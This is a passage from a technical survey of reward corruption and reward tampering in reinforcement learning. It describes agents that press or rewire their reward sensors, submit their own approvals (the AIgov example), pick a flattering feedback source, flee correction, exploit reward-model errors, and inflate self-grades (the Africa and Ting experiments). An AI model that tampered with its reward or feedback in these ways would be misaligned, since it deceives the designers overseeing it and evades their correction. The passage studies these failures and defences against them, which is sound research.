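Designers may know something about the shape of the true reward. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that it changes gradually from state to state, while corruption produces isolated spikes. The designers supply a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and the true rewards must satisfy

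|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Two observed rewards conflict if they differ by more than this limit, which means at least one of them is wrong. To work out which, the algorithm ranks the states by their number of conflicts, or by the total size of those conflicts. It starts with the highest-ranked state and works down, marking each state as corrupt if it conflicts with any other state not yet marked. It stops at the first state with no such conflict.

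Mancuso and colleagues prove that this method finds all the corrupt states and no others if two conditions hold. At least one state must be sound, and every corrupt state must conflict more with the sound states than any sound state conflicts with all the other states. These conditions rule out the mirror world, where nearly every state is corrupt and most of the corrupt readings fit together smoothly.

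In the first test, the true reward is 10 at the goal in one corner of a five-by-five grid and falls in steps to 6 along the far edges. Two other corners have an observed reward of 11 but a true reward of 6. The distance between tiles is the number of moves between them. Each corrupted corner conflicts with eight other tiles, including a neighbour with an observed reward of 6. An uncorrupted tile can conflict only with the two corrupted corners, so the algorithm correctly identifies those corners as corrupted.

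The agent then gives each marked state x the lowest reward consistent with the sound states, which is the largest value of R(y) − d(x, y) over all sound states y. If some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state, an agent that is optimal under these replacement rewards is also optimal for the true reward.

An agent trained on the raw readings collected an observed total of 73 but a true total of 48. An agent trained with detection collected a true total of 64, the same as one trained on the true reward. The results were the same on a second grid where the best route had to cross faulty tiles, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Learning with detection took about twice as many episodes as learning from the true reward, although Mancuso and colleagues warn that this measure is noisy.

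The method relies heavily on the distances, including their scale. In the flat, the true reward is 0 in the hallway and 0.8 in the kitchen, so the designers must put these rooms at least 0.8 apart. To catch the shower's false reading of 1, they must put the shower less than 1 away from a sound state that reads 0, such as the hallway. If they choose a distance of 1 or more because bathrooms can be very dirty, the reading looks acceptable. Setting the distance correctly therefore requires knowing how dirty a shower could plausibly be, which comes close to knowing that the reading is wrong.

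The method can also miss corrupt rewards and flag true ones. If a sensor gets gradually less accurate towards the bathroom, its readings may never conflict, so the method may not detect the corruption. If the only true reward is at a finish line and the track just before it is worth nothing, the method will mistake that reward for a corrupt spike unless the distance measure allows for the jump. Learning from one run at a time requires the stronger assumption that corrupt states stand out within every run.

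### A cap on the share of corrupted readings

Other methods limit how many rewards are wrong but make no assumption about which ones. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) assumes that each observed reward is independently replaced with probability ε, which must be less than one half. The replacement can be any number and can depend on the state, the action and everything that has happened so far.

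Instead of the ordinary mean, their algorithm uses a trimmed mean for each state-action pair. It splits the pair's readings into two halves, uses the first to set upper and lower cut-offs, and averages the readings in the second that fall between them. A further check replaces an implausibly large estimate with zero. After T samples, the error in the estimated values is at most of order

1/√T + σ√ε

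where σ reflects the size and spread of the true rewards. This leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the discount and on how rarely the agent visits some pairs. The first term disappears with more data, but the second doesn't.

Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order σ√ε, using two worlds that produce the same readings. For example, a sensor might read 10 on 1% of occasions and 0 otherwise. The true reward could always be 0, with 1% of the readings corrupt. Or it could be 10 on 1% of occasions, with the 1% of corrupt readings happening to follow the same pattern. The average true reward is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The standard deviation in the second case is about 1, so the gap is about σ√ε. If the true reward for a pair never varies, this ambiguity disappears, and the median of the readings eventually equals the true reward exactly.

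The limit of one half applies to every pair separately, so this method can't correct the shower, where every reading is wrong.

### A cap on total corruption

Much of the theory limits the total size of the errors instead. The usual setting is a linear bandit, a task in which each decision stands alone. In each of T rounds, d numbers describe each available action, and its true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with weights the agent doesn't know. After seeing the action and the noisy reward, an adversary adds an error cₜ. The total corruption is

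Z = |c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_T|

and regret here means the true reward lost over all T rounds.

Ordinary regression is fragile in this setting because some readings matter much more than others. If the agent has tried an action a thousand times, one false reading hardly changes the estimate. If it has tried nothing similar before, that reading is its only evidence. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore give each reading the weight

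w = min(1, α/u)

where u measures how uncertain the agent was about that action when it took it, and α is a threshold. A reading's influence on the estimate is at most w × u, which is never more than α. All the corruption together can therefore shift the estimate by at most αZ.

If the designers know Z, or an upper limit on it, the regret is at most of order d√T + dZ, ignoring logarithms. Earlier methods without further restrictions on the corruption either had a bound of order d√T + dZ√T or were too slow to run in practice. With d = 5, T = 10,000 and Z = 100, the new bound is about 1,000. The old one is about 50,000, which is more than the 10,000 the agent would lose by earning nothing when every round was worth 1. Other researchers had already proved that regret of order d√T is unavoidable even without corruption, and that corruption can add dZ, so the method of He and colleagues is close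 to the best possible.

If the designers don't know Z, they have to guess it. He and colleagues show that their method can lose reward at a constant rate per round if the guess is too low. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because any algorithm whose regret without corruption is at most R can lose reward at a constant rate once Z reaches the order of R/d. For an algorithm that is nearly optimal on clean data, R/d is about √T. Over 10,000 rounds, that threshold is around 100, which an adversary can reach by shifting 1% of the rewards by 1 each. Over a million rounds, shifting 0.1% of them is enough.

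*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extends the weighting to nonlinear functions and to tasks with several steps. Its bound replaces d with the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of inputs in which functions that match on the earlier inputs can still differ on the next. The bound is informative only if this number is small. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) adapts the weights to a fixed set of past data.

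For tasks with several steps, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports that regret of order √T plus the total corruption is achievable, with a matching lower bound. Here, T is the number of episodes, and the total corruption includes corruption of the transitions.

The most recent progress is on tasks where the true rewards also change from round to round. Algorithms for these tasks often choose actions at random and divide each reward by the probability of the chosen action, which makes the estimate right on average. But if an adversary waits to corrupt the reward until the agent takes an action that had a 1% chance, this division multiplies the corruption by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) limits this effect and reduces the best known bound from √(d³T) + dZ to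 d√T + dZ, but its method is too slow to be practical for large or continuous sets of actions. The table gives the main bounds for linear rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| True rewards | Adversary sets the error | Best upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | After seeing the action | d√T + dZ | d√T + dZ |
| Changing | After seeing the action | d√T + dZ | d√T + dZ |
| Fixed or changing | Before seeing the action | d√T + √d·Z′ | d√T + √d·Z′ |

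In the last row, the adversary fixes an error for every action in advance, and Z′ is at least as large as Z because it also counts errors on actions the agent doesn't take.

These bounds are useful only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds. That may be a reasonable assumption for an attacker who pays for fake clicks or ratings, but nothing limits the total corruption from a permanent fault. The shower adds 1 to the reward at every step the robot spends there, so after 10,000 such steps Z = 10,000 and the bound exceeds any possible loss. The guarantee covers a robot that rarely enters the shower, but an agent that seeks observed reward has an incentive to return.

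### Faults that the predictor cannot represent

A predictor might also resist corruption that it is too simple to represent. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who changes rewards to make an agent learn a particular policy. The true reward is again a weighted sum of known features, and the transitions have a similar linear form.

Suppose a single number x describes each action, and the predictor multiplies it by one learned weight. Working slowly has x = 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5, and working quickly has x = 1 and a true reward of 1. An attacker wants the robot to work slowly. To keep the total corruption small, the attacker must leave the reward for working slowly unchanged, because the robot will collect it in nearly every round if the attack works. But the only weight that fits a reward of 0.5 at x = 0.5 is 1, which also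 predicts the correct reward of 1 for working quickly. If the predictor had a separate entry for each action, the attacker could make working quickly look worthless by corrupting its reward only on the rare occasions when the robot tried it.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for whether an attack can succeed with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They search for feature weights that leave the rewards along the attacker's target policy unchanged but make that policy strictly better than the alternatives in every state it visits. If such weights exist, the attack can succeed in this way. If they don't, the total corruption must grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even when the learning algorithm has no special defences. They also fitted linear models to more complex environments, and the environments their test classed as robust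 were markedly harder to attack. They warn that the guarantee applies to the linear model and may not hold for the environment itself.

A robust result on this test means that an attack would require a lot of corruption, but it could still succeed. This matters for a permanent fault, which can corrupt the reward on every visit without effort from anyone. The test also assumes that the features describe the true reward exactly. A large neural network comes closer to having a separate entry for each action, because it can fit an unusual reward in one place without changing its predictions much elsewhere.

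Restricting the predictor's inputs can have a similar effect. Suppose it receives the robot's action but not the room. If the robot stands still for 100 steps, and the observed reward is 1 for the 5 steps in the shower and 0 for the other 95, the predicted reward for standing still is 0.05 in every room. That is much lower than the 0.8 for vacuuming the kitchen. But the predictor also can't distinguish a dirty kitchen from a clean hallway. The 0.05 also depends on where the robot stands. If it spent more than 80 of the 100 steps in the shower, standing still would have a higher predicted reward than vacuuming. Restricting inputs works reliably only if they include everything that determines the true reward and nothing that reveals where the fault is. Designers who could choose such inputs would already know a good deal about the fault.

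## What changes when the agent's own actions corrupt the reward?

A fixed fault corrupts the same readings however the agent behaves. But if the agent's own actions corrupt the reward, training makes the corruption more common, because a falsely high reward encourages the agent to repeat whatever produced it. A learned predictor doesn't break this cycle, because it passes the false reward on to the policy. It also makes errors of its own that a policy can exploit.

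### How tampering takes over the training data

The robot from the earlier example can do its task, for a true reward of 0.6, or press its reward sensor, which then reads 1 although the true reward is 0. At first the robot has no reason to press, but learning agents usually try some actions at random. If 1% of its decisions are presses, the records will contain a few rewards of 1 for pressing, and the predictor will learn to output 1 for pressing and 0.6 for the task. The policy then shifts towards the action with the higher prediction, so the next round of records contains more presses.

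How quickly this happens depends on the learning algorithm. A simple algorithm multiplies, each round, the odds of pressing by eᵈ, where d is the gap between the two predictions. Here d is 0.4, so the odds grow by a factor of about 1.5 per round.

| Round | Share of presses | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.74 | 0.39 |
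| 15 | 80% | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Anyone watching only the observed reward would see steady improvement.

An outlier filter can remove false rewards while they are rare, but it removes the true ones once most rewards are false. Suppose a filter discards the 10% of readings furthest from the median of the latest round. In round 0, out of 100 readings, 99 are close to 0.6 and one is 1. The filter discards the false reading along with nine true ones, which does little harm. By round 17, presses make up 90% of the data and the median is 1, so the filter discards the ten true readings near 0.6 and leaves only false ones.

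A filter that runs from the start could prevent all this, because the predictor would never be trained on a reward of 1 for pressing. It has to start early, because in round 10 it would remove only 10 of the 36 false readings. The filter would also discard rare successes at the real task, which are often the most useful data an agent has early in training. Filtering each action's readings separately fails as it did for the shower, because every reading for pressing is 1, and a robot that keeps pressing will exceed any fixed limit on total corruption.

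In an early version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues imagine the same loop in a city. A system called AIgov runs the water, electricity, traffic and public funds, and uses a web form to learn what residents want. While experimenting with the form, it discovers that it can submit preferences itself. It approves everything it does, including submitting these approvals, and the residents' answers become a shrinking share of the data.

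Tampering with lasting effects can damage the predictor in another way. Suppose the robot bends its sensor's wiring, the sensor always reads 1 afterwards, and the predictor's inputs don't include the state of the wiring. If 90% of the kitchen records come from after the damage, the predicted reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98 for vacuuming the kitchen and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 for standing still there. The gap between the two predictions has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.08.

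This predictor gives the robot no immediate reason to bend the wiring, because the predictor's outputs are the same either way. But bending it raises the robot's later training rewards, because the designers retrain the predictor on the false readings.

### Tracing the path from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse such indirect effects with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value at the arrow's start when it decides.

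To draw the diagram for a predictor that the designers retrain while the agent acts, start with a square for the first action, A₁. A solid arrow leads from it to the next state, S₂. One arrow from S₂ goes straight to the diamond for the training reward, R₂, because the predictor scores that state. Another goes to D₂, the data recorded there. D₂ has an arrow to f₂, the predictor after retraining, and f₂ has an arrow to R₂. The agent's first action can therefore affect its reward by two routes:

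A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → f₂ → R₂

The agent earns reward on the first route by changing the world, as designers intend, and on the second by changing how the predictor scores the world. Another circle, which represents what the designers really want, also has an arrow to D₂ because uncorrupted data depend on what they want. But D₂ also depends on the state, which the agent can change.

A causal influence diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, meaning something the agent pursues as a means to reward. Changing the data can be such a means only if the agent's action can affect the data and the data can affect its reward. If no chain of arrows runs from the action through the data to the reward, the agent has no instrumental incentive to tamper with the data. Such a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. A reward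 model whose output didn't depend on its feedback would have the same diagram as one that learned from it, even though tampering with the feedback wouldn't change the reward.

Even a proof of absence holds only if the diagram is complete. If the designers didn't know about the short circuit in the shower, they wouldn't draw the arrow for it. The analysis also doesn't show whether a particular agent is capable enough to find a route that exists.

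Everitt and colleagues show that the second route can matter with a small game in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. At the start, the game randomly sets the user's value for each kind of object to +1 or −1. The agent can visit an expert, who reports both values correctly, or a fool, who reports +1 for both regardless of their true values. The reward model is updated as if every report were correct.

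Suppose the agent has time to deliver one diamond and one rock. If it visits the expert, it delivers only what the user likes, which is one object on average, so its observed and true rewards both average 1. If it visits the fool, it delivers both objects and its observed reward is 2, but its true reward averages 0 because each object is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1. An agent that chooses its source of feedback to maximize observed reward will therefore visit the fool.

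Armstrong, Leike and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that an agent that learns its reward function while optimising for it may steer the learning process or refuse to learn. In a variant of the diamond game, the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it feedback. An agent that expects feedback to change its future behaviour, and judges that change by its present reward function, runs away from both.

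### Two explanations of the same reward

The predictor doesn't learn from these rewards that presses don't count. While the sensor works properly, two explanations fit the rewards equally well. Either the reward measures what the designers intended, or it is whatever the sensor reports. The two make different predictions only when someone interferes with the sensor. When the robot presses it, the first explanation predicts a reward of 0 and the second predicts 1. The robot receives 1, which supports the second explanation.

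If tampering affects a share q of the data, a predictor based on the first explanation has an average squared error q higher than one based on the second. Training therefore favours the second explanation even when q is 1%, provided the predictor can represent it.

A strong initial belief in the first explanation only delays this. If the readings have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, each press adds 1/(2σ²) on average to the log odds of the second explanation. With σ = 1, about 28 presses outweigh initial odds of a million to one against it. Unlike in the mirror worlds of the No Free Lunch theorem, where data left the odds unchanged, the data here move the odds towards the explanation that the designers don't want the agent to act on.

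The problem extends beyond this robot. An accurate model of the process that produces the rewards will always predict them at least as well as any other model, so no choice of rewards can penalise a predictor for learning it. Suppose the designers give a reward of −1 whenever they catch the robot pressing the sensor. An accurate predictor will then predict −1 for pressing the sensor when the robot would be caught. It will still predict a high reward for kinds of tampering that the designers don't detect, such as misleading the person who gives the feedback.

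*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a similar argument about an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. The designers send a large reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this.

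Their popular article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, illustrates this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. The agent sees the box through a camera, and its reward is the number the camera records. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded, so the agent can't yet tell which one determines its reward. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records.

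The article also argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would use all the energy it could get to protect its camera, leaving none for people. That conclusion requires much stronger assumptions than the ambiguity does, including that the agent could gain that much power and would defeat humans in a contest. The ambiguity requires only that uncorrupted rewards fit both explanations.

A third explanation is that the sensor reports the true reward except when the robot presses it. This fits both the untampered and the tampered data perfectly, and a robot that maximised the true reward under this explanation wouldn't press the sensor. But it predicts the same readings as the second explanation, so, as with the mirror worlds, the data give no reason to prefer it. The designers have to supply the distinction between a reading and the true reward.

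### Does a trained policy have to pursue reward?

Some researchers object that arguments like these assume a trained policy tries to obtain reward. In policy-gradient training, a reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. If people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but training has not strengthened any tendency to press it. Similarly, people may know that a drug would feel intensely rewarding and still not want to take it. An agent that understands its own training might even avoid the button, because pressing it could change what it cares about.

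The objection also applies to theorems showing that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward. These theorems typically assume that the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly. A real agent that did so would soon destroy itself, so capable agents will explore more selectively and may never try tampering.

This is a good reply to the claim that every agent trained with reward must end up tampering. If the robot never presses its sensor, no false reward enters the records and the loop doesn't start. But the loop can start even if the agent doesn't want reward. The robot in the table has only two actions and no concept of reward, and a few accidental presses are enough to start the loop.

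The reply is also weaker for a reward predictor than for a policy. A trained policy may or may not pursue reward, but designers train a predictor to predict it, so the argument about the two explanations applies directly to the predictor. An algorithm that uses the predictor to compare plans will then choose tampering whenever the plan with the highest predicted reward includes it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that accidentally steps on a reward-changing tile a couple of times may learn to predict high reward for doing so, and then prefer plans that include it.

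For policies trained without such planning, the question remains open. A capable policy that chooses actions for their expected reward will get more reward than one that chooses them only to complete the task, wherever those actions differ, so training may favour the first kind over time. How often this happens probably depends on how many opportunities to tamper come up during training, and on whether the policy has already learned other goals by then.

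### The predictor as a new target

Replacing the raw reward with a predictor also lets the agent exploit the predictor's errors. Suppose all the training rewards are correct, 100 actions have the same true reward, and the predictor's errors on them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the predictor overrates the action with the highest predicted reward by about 0.25, because the policy selects for errors as well as for reward. With 1,000 actions, the average overestimate is about 0.32.

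If the designers keep retraining the predictor on uncorrupted rewards, its overestimates tend to disappear. The robot tries the overrated action and receives less reward than predicted, and retraining lowers the estimate. (An underrated action may stay underrated, because the robot avoids it.) A reward model fitted once to human comparisons isn't corrected this way, even if the comparisons were honest. When the action tampers with the reward, the robot receives the high reward that was predicted, so retraining confirms the error.

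Testing the predictor on more data of the same kind may not reveal the problem. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the predictor's average absolute error on its training data is ε. If a state-action pair makes up a share p of the data, the error on that pair could be as large as ε/p. If every pair has a share of at least p_min, the earlier bound on regret becomes

2ε / (p_min(1 − γ))

Suppose the shower makes up 0.1% of the robot's data and the predictor is right everywhere else. If it predicts a reward of 1 in the shower, where the true reward is 0, its average error is 0.001. That error is enough to send the robot to the shower permanently, with a regret of 8, the largest possible in the flat. The formula guarantees a regret of at most 0.2 only if the average error is 0.00001 or less.

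*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently small expected error in the learned reward function guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions for which a learned reward function with that error can lead to a policy with high regret. This happens because optimisation changes which states the agent reaches and which actions it takes. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as language-model training usually does.

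An imperfect proxy reward would still be safe to optimise if changing the policy to increase the proxy's expected return never decreased the true expected return. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable. They prove that when the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

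The result is so strict because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing. Suppose the robot's flat has a living room where the true reward is 0.4 but the predicted reward is 0.5. The predictions for the kitchen (0.8) and the hallway (0) are correct, so the predictor ranks the three rooms properly. Now compare two ways for the robot to spend an hour:

| | Kitchen | Living room | Hallway | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
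|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| Second policy | 10 min | 38 min | 12 min | 0.450 | 0.387 |

Switching to the second policy raises the predicted reward and lowers the true one.

However, a robot that fully maximised the predicted reward would still spend the whole hour in the kitchen, which is the right choice. A proxy can therefore fail this test and still lead to the best policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, there are always unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that most proxies lead to disaster.

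In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested a seemingly obvious remedy, retraining the reward model on examples of known exploits. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open language model acting as a counsellor, for 200 steps against a reward model that predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations. The reward model's score kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a similar experiment on creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

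To find such habits, they had a second language model regularly read samples of the replies and describe suspicious patterns. They then built about 15,000 comparisons, each pairing a reply that had none of the patterns with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so training examples and fitted a new reward model. When they trained the counsellor against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Most of the exploits differed from those found the first time.

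Both reward models had nearly the same accuracy on the test set, 78.48% and 78.61%, so test accuracy could not show how either would hold up under optimisation. The experiment covered only one round of retraining, and more rounds might work better. The team's choice of new examples may also have limited the benefit. Each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter on the original reward model, so the new data probably carried over some of that model's other errors.

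Correcting the reward during training worked better. In the main version of their method, the second language model wrote a new penalty at most once every five steps, and a judge subtracted 0.5 from a reply's reward for each penalty it triggered. The final benchmark score was 3.80 with penalties and 3.37 without. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the difference was even larger with a different judge. The penalties helped by adding information from outside the reward model. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties can address only exploits that already appear in the model's replies. That would be too late for an agent whose first successful exploit does serious harm or prevents further corrections.

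### Language models that grade themselves

If a language model's reward is the grade it gives its own answer, its action sets the reward directly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies this case. Wireheading means manipulating the reward process instead of doing the task.

They first prove that if some action always yields the maximum reward of 1, and doing the task never yields more than r_task on average, the agent should always choose the first action. Tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing the task once and then behaving optimally is worth at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

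1 − r_task

which is positive whenever the task pays less than the maximum. For a self-grading model, the winning action is to write any answer at all and give it a grade of 1.

They then trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. Each run used one of three conditions:

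- In the control condition, the model only answered, and an external check determined the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the reward still came from the external check.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them separates the effect of controlling the reward from that of merely giving a grade. Training ran for 500 rounds with the REINFORCE algorithm.

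When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. When grades determined the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries and was about 0.20 on film reviews. When they didn't, it was still about 0.55 on summaries but close to zero or negative on reviews and arithmetic.

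On summaries, control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92, and the rest appeared without that control. Some of the rest may come from the measure rather than from overconfidence. Even a good summary usually shares only some of its words with the reference, so a model that graded a decent summary 0.7 could look overconfident. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable because both used the same measure.

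Models that inflated their grades didn't always stop doing the task. Mistral still answered about 75% of the arithmetic questions correctly in the self-grading condition. Its reward no longer depended on whether the answers were right, so it may have kept an ability it already had.

Grade inflation was much lower when the grades had no effect on the reward. This is more useful to know than that rewarding a model for high grades produces high grades, which is hardly surprising. The experiment used two small models and an easy form of tampering, so it can't show how larger models would behave. Africa and Ting warn that removing the grades' effect on the reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could still inflate its grades because they may influence whether people trust it, deploy it or use its answers as future training data.

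## Does feedback on actions the agent did not take solve the problem?

Feedback on actions the agent did not take solves part of the problem. If an agent can learn about an action without taking it, the action can't corrupt the feedback about itself. Under some conditions this is enough to recover the right behaviour, but those conditions are demanding. Corruption can depend on what the agent does but not on what it asks about, and the feedback must be accurate when nothing has tampered with it.

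### Why ordinary reward can't expose a corrupt state

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only from readings it takes in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. The robot's only evidence about the shower comes from readings it takes there, the one place where its sensor fails. Its kitchen and hallway readings are right, but no number of them would show that the shower's reading of 1 is false. A language model that grades its own answers has the same problem.

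Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. In state s, the agent receives a randomly chosen state s′ and R̂ₛ(s′), the reward of s′ as observed from s. This observed reward is blank if s′ can't be observed from s. Ordinary reward is the special case where the observed reward is blank for every state except the current one.

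The paper's smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, and any reading the agent takes in a corrupt state may be false. With ordinary reward, the agent reads only the reward of the state it is in, and gets 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. With decoupled feedback, it reads both rewards from each state, and gets 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂ both times. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt to explain these readings.

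| True rewards of s₁ and s₂ | Ordinary reward | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Neither | Neither |
| 0 and 0 | s₂ | Both |
| 1 and 1 | s₁ | Both |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

Since both states can't be corrupt, ordinary reward leaves three possible reward functions and decoupled feedback leaves one.

### When the agent can learn the true reward

Everitt and colleagues generalize this example. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It can then learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either

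- from at least one state known to be safe, or
- from more than 2q states.

A reading from a safe state is always right. If at most q observers are wrong and there are more than 2q in total, then more than q are right. The right ones all give the same answer, so a majority vote finds it. The two-state example has q = 1 and only two observers, one fewer than this guarantee needs. The agent could still find the right answer because the observers agreed. If they had disagreed, it couldn't have told which one was corrupt.

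The proof uses an agent that moves at random until it has observed every state from every other state that allows the observation. The expected time this takes is finite, but the bound on it is about 21 billion steps for a flat with 10 states and 4 actions, where the longest trip takes 5 steps on average by the best route. A sensible exploration strategy would be much faster, so the theorem is useful for showing what an agent can learn but not for estimating how long learning will take.

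With ordinary reward, an agent that maximised the expected true reward could still have an average regret of 0.9 per step in a world with ten risky states. Under the conditions above, the same kind of agent's average regret shrinks to zero. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues consider a simple strategy that first learns the true reward and then runs a standard algorithm on it. After t steps, this strategy's total regret is roughly of order √t, so its average regret tends to zero. If the agent kept losing reward at a constant rate in some world it considered possible, its expected regret would eventually exceed the simple strategy's. That can't happen, because the agent already chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward.

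Several kinds of feedback are already decoupled to some degree. An agent can infer rewards from a person's actions, but mostly for states a few steps away, so some states may have too few observers. Stories can describe almost any state and reach the agent almost anywhere. A supervisor can also evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in the lab, which serves as the safe state. Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluations could overcome faulty sensors under fairly realistic assumptions, while ordinary reward and watching people probably could not.

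The No Free Lunch theorem still applies if nothing limits the corruption, because a world where every observer is wrong in the same way looks just like one where every observer is right.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) turns this idea into a training algorithm. The agent learns from approval, which is a supervisor's rating of an action. Like a value function, this rating accounts for the action's later consequences, so the algorithm sets the discount factor to 0 and trains the agent to choose the action with the highest immediate approval.

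One way to protect approval from tampering would be to make the agent propose each action and wait for a rating before acting. Even if the action then damaged the feedback system, its own rating would already be in. But this would require a person to respond at every step. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. In each state s, the algorithm

1. draws an action a from the policy, which the agent carries out
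2. draws a second action k from the same policy, independently of the first, and asks the supervisor about it
3. uses the feedback to make k more or less likely, and makes no update for a.

Sometimes a and k are the same action, but only by chance.

Let h(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of k. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds some amount c to the feedback, which can depend on the state the agent has just reached but not on k. Each update is then proportional to

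(h(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)

where π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k, and ∇log π(k | s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws a and k independently, c is independent of k, and the average update splits into two parts:

E[h(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The first part is the update from uncorrupted approval. The last factor in the second part is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

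E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

So corruption of any size has no effect on the average update. If the agent asks about the action it takes, as in ordinary training, c depends on k and the split fails. The average update then includes a push towards actions that raise c.

Take the robot that can either do its task, with a true approval of 0.6, or press its sensor, with a true approval of 0. Suppose that pressing adds 1 to any feedback that arrives in that step, and that the robot currently presses 10% of the time. If the algorithm adjusts the log odds of pressing, ∇log π is 0.9 for pressing and −0.1 for the task. There are four possible combinations:

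| Action taken | Action asked about | Chance | Feedback | ∇log π | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | 81% | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.0486 |
| Task | Press | 9% | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Press | Task | 9% | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.0144 |
| Press | Press | 1% | 1 | 0.9 | +0.0090 |

The products add up to −0.054, so training makes pressing less likely. Uncorrupted approval gives the same figure, 0.9 × 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.054, because the false 1 contributes −0.009 in the third row and +0.009 in the fourth, and these cancel. Without decoupling, the robot would get 1 for pressing and 0.6 for the task. The average update would then be 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 − 0.054 = +0.036, so training would make pressing more likely.

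The cancellation holds only on average. If pressing added 100 instead of 1, the average would still be −0.054, but a single update could be as low as −10 or as high as +90. Decoupling turns systematic corruption into random noise, which the algorithm still has to average out.

### Fitting a predictor to decoupled feedback

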